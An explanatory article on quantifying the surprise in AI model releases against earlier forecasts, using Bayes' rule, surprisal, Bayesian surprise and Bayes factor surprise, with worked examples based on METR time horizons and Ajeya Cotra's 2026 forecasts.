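# Measuring the surprise in an AI model release against prior forecasts

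## Why only the unexpected part of a release should change beliefs

Companies that develop large AI models release new versions every few months and publish test scores with each one. Forecasters use those scores to revise their views about where AI is heading, and how far they should revise them depends on what they expected before the release. Measuring the surprise in a release means calculating the difference between its results and an earlier expectation, in a way that other people can check.

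OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, the model succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 2 hours and 17 minutes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that this was 25 times the figure for GPT-4, released 29 months earlier, in March 2023. Although the gain was large, Epoch judged it consistent with the longer-term trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had already found that the length of task AI could handle doubled about every seven months, which gives a factor of about 18 over 29 months. In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford found that the model's advance on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, was also in line with the trend.

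For someone who had already extended that trend line, GPT-5 was mostly evidence that the trend had held for a few more months, which had been likely but not certain.

The same facts mildly disappointed other people, who had thought a bigger jump quite possible. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt recalled reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant AI completing 8-hour tasks by August. Task length had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically, so progress had sped up but still fell short of what he had expected. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI could do all AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. He later added that most of this change came from the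 year as a whole and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up.

### Credence, Bayes' rule and a worked example

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Bayes' rule gives the credence that a person should hold in a hypothesis $H$ after seeing a result $E$:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

Here $P(H)$ is the credence before the result, $P(E\mid H)$ is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, and $P(E)$ is the overall probability that the person gave to the result, whether or not the hypothesis is true. $P(E)$ is the denominator, so someone who expected $E$ more firmly divides by a larger number.

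Suppose someone has a credence of 30% that AI progress will speed up over the next two years. A new model is due, and they think it 80% likely that the release will be strong, meaning that it will score above a threshold they have fixed beforehand. A strong release is a little more likely if progress is about to speed up. Their beliefs then amount to something like this, spread over 1,000 equally likely ways the future could go:

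| | Strong release | Weak release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up | 260 | 40 | 300 |
| Progress does not speed up | 540 | 160 | 700 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

If the release is strong, progress speeds up in 260 of the 800 remaining cases, so the credence rises from 30% to 32.5%. If the release is weak, progress speeds up in 40 of the 200 remaining cases, so the credence falls to 20%. The expected strong release therefore moves the credence by 2.5 percentage points, while the unexpected weak release moves it by 10. The average of the two later credences, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 32.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 30%, which equals the starting credence.

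That last equality holds for any numbers. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave it the name in the title; textbooks know it as the law of total expectation, and *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on a statistics blog, cites Goldstein (1983) for it. The proof is short. Either $H$ is true and $E$ occurs, or $H$ is true and $E$ does not occur, so the probabilities of those two cases add up to $P(H)$:

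$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

Subtracting $P(H)$ from both sides shows that the possible shifts in belief, each multiplied by its probability, sum to zero. A result with four-to-one odds in its favour therefore moves a credence a quarter as far as its absence would. If the person in the example had been 95% sure of a strong release, and a weak one would still have lowered their credence from 30% to 20%, a strong one would have raised it only to about 30.5%.

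As Joe Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, a person can still predict which way new evidence will probably move them. The person in the table should be 80% sure that their credence is about to go up. Their expected change is still zero, because the smaller chance of a larger fall cancels the likely gain.

In Carlsmith's example, someone is 80% confident that a future GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%, and if it is not, at 10%. Their probability today should then be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But if they underrate their future alarm and guess that a scary-smart GPT-6 would raise their probability only to 20%, they would say 18% today. They would also expect a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe to be worth $20 to them if GPT-6 is scary smart, so they would gladly agree now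 to sell it for $30 in that case. When the scary-smart model arrives, their probability is actually 50%, and they must sell for $30 a ticket they now value at $50.

Bayes' rule also limits how much an expected release can raise a credence. Since $P(E\mid H)$ cannot exceed 1, the later credence cannot exceed $P(H)/P(E)$. If a strong release was 80% expected, a credence of 30% can rise to at most 37.5%. Carlsmith applies this limit to people who dismiss AI risk while accepting that AI will keep improving. If someone puts the risk at one in five million and also thought it more likely than not that GPT-6 would be at least as impressive as it turns out to be, seeing it can at most double their estimate, to one in two and a half million. Anyone who jumps to 1% instead has found a mistake in their earlier number. Carlsmith advises them to admit the mistake and keep the new number rather than stay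 at a bad estimate for the sake of consistency.

An improbable result need not be informative about a given hypothesis. If the 200 weak releases in the table had split 60 and 140 between the rows, a weak release would have been just as unlikely, but the credence would have stayed at 30%. A result's improbability and its effect on a belief therefore have separate formulas.

The other qualification is that feeling surprised by a release is a poor guide to what a person would have predicted if asked. Carlsmith describes trying the newest language models and feeling a jolt of "real deal", though he had expected in the abstract that they would improve fast. Such a jolt is evidence about how vividly a person had imagined the future. This is the practical reason to write expectations down before a release.

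### What forecasters try to predict

Most recorded expectations about AI concern benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, which lets people compare models with each other and with humans.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A program checks whether the model's final answer exactly matches the correct one. The best model tested scored 6.9%, while six university students, each given an hour for 20 of the problems, scored from 40% to 90%.

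*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine. Guessing gives a score of 25%. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9% in the paper, which estimated expert performance at 89.8%.

Scores like these cannot exceed 100%, so a benchmark can no longer distinguish between the leading models once they score close to that limit. Two newer measures are designed to avoid this problem.

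The time horizon is METR's measure, the one behind the GPT-5 figure above. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times over. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes humans a time $t$:

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

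The function $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic curve, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t=h$ the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty by how long a human would take, and a model with a two-hour horizon may well finish a two-hour task in minutes. This measure has a ceiling too, because it needs tasks long enough that the model fails. In May 2026 METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

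The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, initially nearly 40, into a single scale. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is from the results of AI models tested on several of them, and places every AI model on the scale. Epoch AI set the units by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

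A record on this scale can also be unremarkable. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini stood at 136.6. At that rate, it would have reached about 161 by 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 set a new record of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8, which includes the projected score. The comparison is loose because Epoch's series of record scores includes Fable 5 itself, but the result gave anyone who had followed the trend little reason to change their beliefs.

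Turning such a measure into a test of expectations requires a forecast question, which concerns an event or a number, has a deadline, and is answered by people before the outcome is known. The question is later resolved, or settled, by a rule its writer set in advance. One question in a 2021 forecasting contest was about the best accuracy any model would reach on MATH by the end of June 2022. The rule and the deadline can matter as much as the technology. Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, notes that the paper with the winning result of 50% came out on 29 June, one day before the deadline, and that the best published result until then had been about 7%. If the paper had come out two days later, the same model would have existed, but the question would have resolved far lower.

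### Whose expectation, as of when, about what

Measuring how surprising a release was means comparing it with a baseline expectation, which requires choosing whose expectation to use, as of what date, and about which quantity. Commentary on new models often leaves all three choices unstated, which is one reason people can argue at length over whether a release was a shock.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

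How surprising a release is depends on the person, because people differ in what they know and how they reason from it. GPT-5 was on schedule for anyone who relied on the long-run trend, but slower than Greenblatt expected. A newspaper reader who had last tried a chatbot in 2023 might have found it astonishing, and all three could be right about their own surprise. It also matters whether the person committed to a forecast beforehand. Newsroom America reports that after METR's November update, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. That may well be true, but a remark made after the results are in carries less weight than a probability recorded in advance.

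The date of a forecast matters because expectations change as information arrives. Early in February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By 5 March Cotra had dropped the January forecast as much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. A 50-hour model in December would be surprisingly high against the January forecast, beyond its 80th percentile, but disappointing against the March guess. So a claim of surprise has to specify an information set, meaning everything the forecaster could have known on the stated date.

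A release can beat expectations on one measure and miss them on another. GPT-5 set a record on the ECI, but Wildeford observed that it did not outperform Grok 4, which was a month older, on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. METR's newest results show the same unevenness on a larger scale. Progress on tasks that a computer can check is still exponential, but when models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, the staff found none of the evaluations useful.

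Even with a single measure, a forecaster has to choose a unit. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test the natural assumption that any tenfold increase in time horizon is the same amount of progress. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI, while beyond that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster who treated those two jumps alike would have been too surprised by the first and not surprised enough by the second.

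## How to put a number on surprise

News reports on a new model usually mention whether it set a record, but a record may be just what people expected. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013), a review of research on learning, distinguishes novelty, which an observer recognises by comparing something with memories, from surprise, which comes from comparing it with an expectation. The best scores on most benchmarks rise every few months, so a new record is usually novel but often unsurprising.

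Several formulas compare a result with an expectation, and they can rank the same releases differently. Most need a forecast distribution (the probabilities a forecaster gave to every possible result) rather than just a best guess.

### Surprisal

The oldest measure comes from information theory. If a forecaster gave probability $p$ to what happened, its surprisal, as Anikin (2026), in *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, defines it, is

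$$s=-\log_2 p$$

Surprisal is measured in bits. An event that the forecaster thought certain has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with a probability of a half has 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10. Each halving of the probability adds a bit. Because surprisal is logarithmic, the surprisals of successive pieces of news can be added together, which helps when a result leaks out in stages.

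*Semantic and Cognitive Tools to Aid Statistical Science* (2019) recommends translating bits into coin tosses. A result with a surprisal of $s$ bits is as improbable as $s$ heads in a row from a fair coin. A result with a probability of 2.3% has a surprisal of 5.5 bits, so it is less likely than five heads in a row but more likely than six. The comparison is familiar to readers, but *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference* (2025) points out that it is not a universal scale of surprise. People still have to decide for themselves how many heads in a row would make them suspect the coin.

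Benchmark scores are harder to handle because a score can take any value in a range. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for a score is a bell curve centred at 80% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the model scores 90%. On a continuous curve, any exact value has a probability of zero and therefore an infinite surprisal. Using the height of the curve in place of the probability gives a finite result, but that result depends on the units of the score, and a measure of surprise should not. The height at 90 is 0.0108, which gives 6.5 bits. If someone writes the scores as fractions, with 0.9 in place of 90, the height becomes 1.08 and the same formula gives −0.1 bits.

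One remedy is to divide the scale into bands and use the probability of the band that contains the result. The forecaster above gave a probability of about 1.1% to scores between 89.5 and 90.5, so the surprisal is again 6.5 bits, but it no longer depends on the units. It still depends on the width of the band. The five-point band from 87.5 to 92.5 has a probability of 6.1%, which gives a surprisal of only 4.0 bits. Surprisals are comparable only when they use the same bands.

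The other remedy is a tail probability, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the actual one. The forecaster gave 2.3% to a score of 90 or more, which is 5.5 bits of surprise. Counting scores of 70 or less as equally extreme doubles the probability and removes one bit, so the forecaster should choose between one tail and two before the release. Tail probabilities tend to understate the information in a result. *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023) treats the surprisal computed from a tail probability as a lower bound on the information that the result supplies against the model behind the forecast. A low surprisal means that the result gave little reason to doubt the forecast, but it does not show that the result supported the forecast.

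With either remedy, surprisal has a meaning only within a specified model, as *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) notes, and forecasters rarely specify their whole model. If a forecaster publishes only a median and a range, whoever calculates the surprisal has to fill in the far tails. For a result four standard deviations above the centre, a bell curve gives a tail probability of about 1 in 30,000, or 15 bits. A Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, gives about 1 in 300, or 8 bits, when scaled to the same standard deviation. Nearly half of the apparent surprise in the first figure therefore comes from an assumption that the forecaster may never have made.

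### Percentiles, residuals and months

The outcome percentile is the share of the forecast distribution that lies below the actual result. It needs no bands, doesn't change with the units, and makes it easy to check a forecaster's calibration over many questions. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about a tenth of the results should land above the 90th percentile and about half above the 50th.

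In January 2026, Cotra forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale fits her median and range reasonably well if its standard deviation is about 0.84 doublings. A 50-hour model would be 1.06 doublings above her median, at about the 90th percentile, with a tail surprisal of 3.3 bits.

Percentiles bunch together at the ends. The 99.9th and the 99.99th look almost alike, though the tail surprisals are 10 and 13 bits. Percentiles also fail badly when a forecast has two peaks. Suppose a forecaster thinks a company is equally likely to release a minor update, which would score about 65, or a new generation, which would score about 90. The forecaster allows a standard deviation of 3 points around each score. A score of 77.5 is then exactly at the 50th percentile, and it equals the average of the forecast, so a comparison with the average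 shows no error. But the forecaster gave a score between 77 and 78 almost no chance, and its surprisal is more than 15 bits.

The residual is the actual result minus the result that the baseline predicted. By itself it leaves out how sure the forecaster was: a miss of 10 points means one thing from someone who allowed for 2 points either way and another from someone who allowed for 20. The standardised residual corrects for this by dividing by the standard deviation of the forecast:

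$$z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}$$

where $y$ is the result, $\mu$ the prediction and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If the result itself is uncertain, $\sigma$ should cover that too. Claude Fable 5's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was about 1.5 points above the trend, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. The standardised residual is therefore at most about 0.8, and any uncertainty about the trend line makes it smaller.

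For a bell-curve forecast and a narrow band of width $w$, surprisal and the standardised residual have a simple relation:

$$s\approx\log_2\frac{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}{w}+\frac{z^2}{2\ln 2}$$

The term on the left depends only on how widely the forecaster spread the probabilities, and the term on the right only on the size of the miss. When $\sigma$ is fixed, surprisal and squared error therefore rank results in the same order. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) sets out this relation along with many others. When forecasters have different $\sigma$, the two measures can give different answers about who was more surprised.

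The easiest measure to understand is how many months early a result came, counted from the release to the date when the baseline would have reached the same result. For a straight trend line, this is the residual divided by the expected monthly gain. Fable 5 scored 1.5 points above a trend line that rises 14 points a year, so its result came a little over one month early.

A figure in months depends heavily on the slope of the baseline. Cotra's hypothetical 50-hour model is 1.06 doublings above her median. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, it would be more than seven months early, but at the 2025 rate of one every 135 days, it would be less than five months early. The measure is also unreliable near the top of a benchmark. If a trend line takes a year to climb from 95% to 96%, a model that scores one point above the line counts as twelve months early, though a few lucky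 answers could account for the difference. Like a raw residual, a figure in months also leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty.

### Why a vague forecaster is always surprised

Two forecasters predict a model's score on the same benchmark. One is confident and uses the earlier bell curve, centred at 80 with a standard deviation of 5. The other is vague and thinks every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The model scores 90.

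| | Confident forecaster | Vague forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Residual (points) | +10 | +40 |
| Standardised residual | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Outcome percentile | 97.7 | 90 |
| Surprisal of the one-point band | 6.53 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Expected surprisal | 4.37 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Surprisal minus its expected value | 2.16 bits | 0 bits |

The vague forecaster gave 1% to every one-point band, so any score produces 6.64 bits of surprisal, slightly more than the confident forecaster gets for a fairly bad miss. Someone who looked only at surprisal would conclude that the release greatly surprised both forecasters.

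The expected surprisal in the table is the average over all possible results, each weighted by the probability that the forecaster gave it. Information theorists call it entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Subtracting the expected surprisal from the actual surprisal shows whether a result was more surprising than the forecaster should have expected. For the confident forecaster, it was about 2 bits more surprising. Had the model scored exactly 80, the surprisal would have been 0.7 bits below its expected value. The difference is always zero for the vague forecaster, but that is not a sign of skill. Raw surprisal is the right figure for comparing the two forecasters, because it rises with vagueness as well as with error. By that measure, the confident forecaster still did slightly better, despite missing by two standard deviations.

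Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner (2016), in *Balancing New Against Old Information*, make the same point with a car park. A driver at a shopping mall may park next to a green BMW with a 5 on its number plate. That exact combination is very unlikely, but the driver had no expectation about the neighbouring car, so it causes no surprise. In another example, colleagues wait to hear which of four candidates will become chief executive. One gives the first candidate about a 75% chance and the second about 25%, while another has no opinion and gives each candidate 25%. If the second candidate wins, the surprisal is 2 bits for both colleagues. For the colleague with no opinion, it would have been 2 bits whoever won, whereas the colleague with a favourite expected only about 0.8 bits on average.

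Faraji and colleagues propose a different correction, "confidence-corrected surprise", which compares a person's current beliefs with those that someone with no prior opinion would form from the new observation alone. By this measure too, the committed colleague in the example is the more surprised of the two.

### Bayesian surprise

A forecaster may also want to know how much a result should change their mind, which surprisal does not measure. *A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) introduced a separate measure for this. Its main example is the "snow" on an untuned television. Each frame is a random pattern of dots, so any particular frame is extremely improbable and contains a lot of information in the technical sense, but viewers find it very boring. The snow does surprise them when it first appears, because it might mean a storm, an earthquake or a child playing with the remote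 control. After a few seconds they believe the screen is showing random dots, and further frames do not change that belief.

Baldi therefore measured the distance between an observer's beliefs before the data (the prior) and after it (the posterior). He used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities and averages it, with one of the two sets as the weights. The result depends on which set supplies the weights. For hypotheses $H_i$ and a result $E$, the two versions are:

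$$\text{posterior to prior:}\quad \sum_i P(H_i\mid E)\,\log_2\frac{P(H_i\mid E)}{P(H_i)}$$

$$\text{prior to posterior:}\quad \sum_i P(H_i)\,\log_2\frac{P(H_i)}{P(H_i\mid E)}$$

Baldi originally defined surprise as the divergence from prior to posterior. Itti and Baldi reversed the direction in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, and both versions are still used under the same name.

In an invented example of the calculation, a forecaster has three hypotheses about AI progress. Before a model's release, the forecaster states how probable a score above 90 would be under each. The model then scores above 90.

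| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of a score above 90 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.04 |
| On-trend progress | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.37 |
| Fast progress | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.59 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.136 | 1.00 |

The products add up to 0.136, the overall probability that the forecaster gave to such a score, so the surprisal is 2.88 bits. Dividing each product by 0.136 gives the posteriors. Fast progress is now about 2.9 times as probable as before, on-trend progress about 0.74 times and slow progress about 0.15 times. The base-2 logarithms of those ratios are 1.56, −0.44 and −2.77. Their average, weighted by the posteriors, is a Bayesian surprise of 0.63 bits from posterior to prior. Reversing the signs and weighting by the priors gives 0.74 bits from prior to posterior. Itti and Baldi call the unit of Bayesian surprise a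 "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis.

If the model had scored 90 or less, which was 86.4% likely, the surprisal would have been 0.21 bits and the Bayesian surprise, measured from posterior to prior, 0.02 bits. The forecaster could have calculated the Bayesian surprise for both outcomes beforehand. Its average, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is 0.10 bits, which is the mutual information between the result and the hypotheses. Forecasters can use this average to judge in advance which results are worth forecasting.

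Suppose the company released the model on a Sunday, which the forecaster had thought 5% likely under all three hypotheses. The surprisal is 4.32 bits, well above the 2.88 bits for the score. But the Bayesian surprise is zero, because Bayes' rule leaves the priors unchanged when an event is equally likely under every hypothesis. Itti and Baldi use such cases to criticise methods that look only for outliers, since a strong outlier can be useless for choosing between hypotheses.

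Bayes' rule also connects the two measures. From posterior to prior, Bayesian surprise equals the surprisal minus the average surprisal that remains once the hypotheses are taken one at a time:

$$-\log_2 P(E)\;-\;\sum_i P(H_i\mid E)\,\big[-\log_2 P(E\mid H_i)\big]$$

*Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* uses this split and calls the remainder perceived uncertainty. In the example the remainder is 2.25 bits, which leaves 2.88 − 2.25 = 0.63 bits. Most of the surprisal arose because even fast progress made a score above 90 less likely than not. Baldi showed that when the change is measured from prior to posterior, the surprisal is instead subtracted from the average surprisal under the separate hypotheses, this time weighted by the priors. That average is 3.62 bits, so the result is 3.62 − 2.88 = 0.74 bits.

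For AI forecasts, the version from posterior to prior is usually safer. If the forecaster had said that a score above 90 was impossible under slow progress, the posterior for slow progress would be zero. Baldi's original version would then be infinite, while the version from posterior to prior would be 0.85 bits. A measure that becomes infinite in such cases is of little use, because people often call things impossible when they mean very unlikely.

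Some evidence suggests that Bayesian surprise resembles everyday surprise. Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips and found that 72% of their gaze shifts went to places on the screen with above-average Bayesian surprise. The figure was 84% for shifts on which all four viewers of a clip agreed. The study concerned flickers and edges, which are very different from beliefs about technology. In *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018), which is closer to the subject, Chhibber, Goh and colleagues asked 106 online participants about facts from Wikipedia. Participants who already knew a fact were far less likely to call it surprising.

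### When the process itself may have changed

*Of bits and wows* (Baldi and Itti, 2010) shows that when someone learns about a process one observation at a time, the Bayesian surprise of each new observation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number already seen. On that reasoning, a forecaster who has followed forty releases should change their mind much less after the next one than a forecaster who has followed four. This assumes that the process stays the same. If a new training method changes the pace of progress, a forecaster who relies on a long record of earlier releases will adapt too slowly.

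Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, propose a measure for this situation. In their illustration, a friend walks to a café every day after work and arrives at about the same time, give or take some traffic. One day a new bridge opens, the friend no longer needs a detour, and the arrival times shift. Someone waiting at the café can work out from the times alone that something has changed. To do so, they should compare how probable today's arrival time is if everything is as before with how probable it would be if the old pattern no longer applied:

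$$S_{BF}=\frac{P(y\mid\text{change})}{P(y\mid\text{no change})}$$

The denominator uses current beliefs, and the numerator uses the broad expectations that the person held before making any observations. This ratio is the Bayes factor surprise. Liakoni and colleagues prove that the correct new belief is a weighted average of an ordinary update and a fresh start that relies on the latest observation alone. The weight on the fresh start is

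$$\gamma=\frac{mS_{BF}}{1+mS_{BF}},\qquad m=\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the probability, before the observation, that a change has just happened.

Suppose a forecaster who trusts a long trend gives a very strong release a probability of 2%. If the trend had broken, they would return to their original, broader expectations, which gave it 20%. The Bayes factor surprise is the ratio 20%/2%, or 10. With a 5% chance of a break between one release and the next, $\gamma$ is about 0.34, which is also the forecaster's new probability that the trend has broken. If both probabilities had been 2%, the Bayes factor surprise would be 1 and the probability of a break would stay at 5%.

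Surprisal ranks these two events in the opposite order. If the forecaster allows for a possible break in the trend, the strong release had an overall probability of 2.9%, or 5.1 bits of surprisal, and the uninformative event had a probability of 2%, or 5.6 bits. The forecaster should still be more willing to abandon the trend after the strong release, even though its surprisal is lower.

Modirshanechi and colleagues compare 18 definitions of surprise, most of them from research on the brain, and sort them into four groups by what they measure. Prediction surprise measures how unlikely an observation was or how far it was from the prediction, and includes both surprisal and the size of a residual. Change-point detection surprise, which includes the Bayes factor measure, indicates whether the environment may have changed. Confidence-corrected surprise explicitly accounts for how confident the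 observer was, as Faraji and colleagues proposed. Information gain surprise measures how much the observer's beliefs changed, and Bayesian surprise is its main example.

The information gain group also includes "postdictive" surprise, which measures the change in a person's next prediction instead of the change in their hypotheses. In the three-hypothesis example, suppose a second benchmark is due and the same probabilities apply to it. The forecaster's probability of a score above 90 rises from 14% to 27%. The postdictive surprise from prior to posterior is 0.08 bits, compared with 0.74 bits for the hypotheses. A result can therefore change someone's explanation of progress much more than it changes their next forecast.

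### Choosing a measure, and choosing the hypotheses

Comparing several forecasters' surprisals over the same bands shows which of them did best on a release. The outcome percentile, or the surprisal minus its expected value, shows whether a result was odd by one forecaster's own standards. "Months early" is a good way to report a gap to general readers if the slope and the uncertainty appear next to it. Bayes factor surprise helps test whether an old trend has ended, and Bayesian surprise helps judge whether a result should change anyone's view of AI progress. Working out how far that view should move, and in which direction, takes more than a single number.

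The main objection to Bayesian surprise is that it depends on which hypotheses the forecaster writes down. In the example, a forecaster who merged slow and on-trend progress into one hypothesis, "not fast", would have given the score above 90 the same probability of 0.136 and reached the same posterior for fast progress, but the Bayesian surprise would have been 0.52 bits instead of 0.63. Merging on-trend and fast progress into "not slow" would have reduced it to 0.31 bits. The beliefs and the result are the same in all three cases. Merging can never raise the figure, so an analyst who wants a release to look uninformative can use coarse categories.

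A missing hypothesis is a bigger problem. Baldi warned that low surprise does not prove that someone has a good set of hypotheses, because the whole set may need an overhaul. Suppose a forecaster has three hypotheses, slow, on-trend and fast progress, and a model achieves a near-perfect score that each gave a 0.1% chance. The surprisal is 10 bits and the Bayesian surprise is zero, the same pattern an irrelevant event would produce. But suppose the forecaster had included a fourth hypothesis, that the test questions were in the training data, with a prior of 1% and a 50% chance of producing such a score. Its probability would have risen to 83%, and the Bayesian surprise would have been 4.9 bits.

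A high surprisal with a low Bayesian surprise therefore means either that the event was irrelevant to the question or that the true explanation was not among the hypotheses considered. Forecasters can guard against the second possibility by writing down their hypotheses before a release, including mundane ones such as leaked test questions, and by publishing the surprisal alongside the Bayesian surprise.

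## Matching a forecast question to a model release

Most AI forecast questions are about the best score any model will have reached by a certain date. A release gives one model's score on one day, often months before the question resolves. To judge whether the release was surprising, someone has to infer what the forecast implied for that day and for that kind of model. Each inference adds an assumption that the forecaster may never have made.

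### From a date to a release

In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence on 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that would be reported by 31 December. Her median was 24 hours, and her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record at 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra later explained that she rounded the record to 5 hours, allowed for two doublings in the year to get 20 hours, and raised that to 24 because growth might have sped up.

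The simplest conversion assumes that the record grows at a constant rate until it reaches the median. If the record is $R$ on day $t_0$ and the median forecast for day $T$ is $M$, the expected record on day $t$ is

$$E(t)=R\left(\frac{M}{R}\right)^{(t-t_0)/(T-t_0)}$$

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 22 days into the 351 days between Cotra's forecast and the deadline. The record had to grow from 5 hours to 24 over the whole period, a factor of 4.8, so in 22 days it should have grown by a factor of $4.8^{22/351}=1.10$, to about 5.5 hours.

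The 5-hour record was already seven weeks old when Cotra made her forecast. Opus 4.5 had come out on 24 November 2025, and she later wrote that she should have counted from then. Counting from that date, 73 of 402 days had passed by 5 February, so the growth factor is 1.33 and the expected record is 6.6 hours. With the 24-hour median fixed, the earlier start makes growth slower (a doubling every 178 days instead of 155), but more of the growth happens before 5 February.

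The 6.6-hour figure is the better baseline. When Cotra made her forecast, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had already been released, but METR did not publish their horizons until 3 and 4 February. The record she saw was therefore out of date, and counting from 14 January would be right only if it had been current. Counting from METR's report on Opus 4.5 (19 December) to its report on Opus 4.6 (20 February) gives 6.5 hours, almost the same as counting from release to release.

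Constant growth on a logarithmic scale is a reasonable assumption because the flat stretch in task difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found is between 2 and 30 minutes, far below this range. A larger problem is that the formula predicts a record, and most releases do not set one. Of the 38 models that Epoch AI lists from January to 9 June 2026, only four set a record on its capabilities index. The expectation for a model chosen in advance, such as a particular company's next release, should usually be lower. Opus 4.5, for example, came out about three points below the record on that index.

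Choosing a model afterwards because it did well biases the result upward, since the higher of two noisy measurements tends to be too high even if each is unbiased. This could happen with GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day as Opus 4.6 and METR published both results together.

### How surprising Claude Opus 4.6 was

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. This was 1.8 times the expected 6.6 hours, a difference of 0.85 doublings. The baseline would not have reached 12 hours until early July, so the result came about five months early.

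But METR's 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours and includes both 6.6 and 5.5. The lower side of the interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.6 doublings. Cotra gave a spread for her forecast only at the end of the year, about 0.84 doublings. If her uncertainty was mainly about the growth rate, the spread should be proportional to the time elapsed, which gives 0.15 doublings at release. If it was mainly about unpredictable jumps, the spread should be proportional to the square root of the time elapsed, which gives 0.36. Combining either figure with the measurement error gives a standardised residual of 1.2 to 1.4 and a tail probability of about one in ten.

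With an exact measurement, the same gap would have been 2.4 to 5.6 standard deviations, so measurement error is the main reason the claim can't be stronger. The result is good evidence against a slowdown and moderate evidence of progress faster than Cotra's median path. It does not show that her year-end forecast was wrong, because 12 hours is still below her 20th percentile for December.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the data. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon in several ways:

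| Calculation | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Ratio to 6.6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As first published on 20 February | 14.5 hours | 2.2 |
| After METR corrected an error on 3 March | 12.0 hours | 1.8 |
| With every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours | 1.4 |
| Adjusted for noise in human completion times | 7.6 hours | 1.1 |
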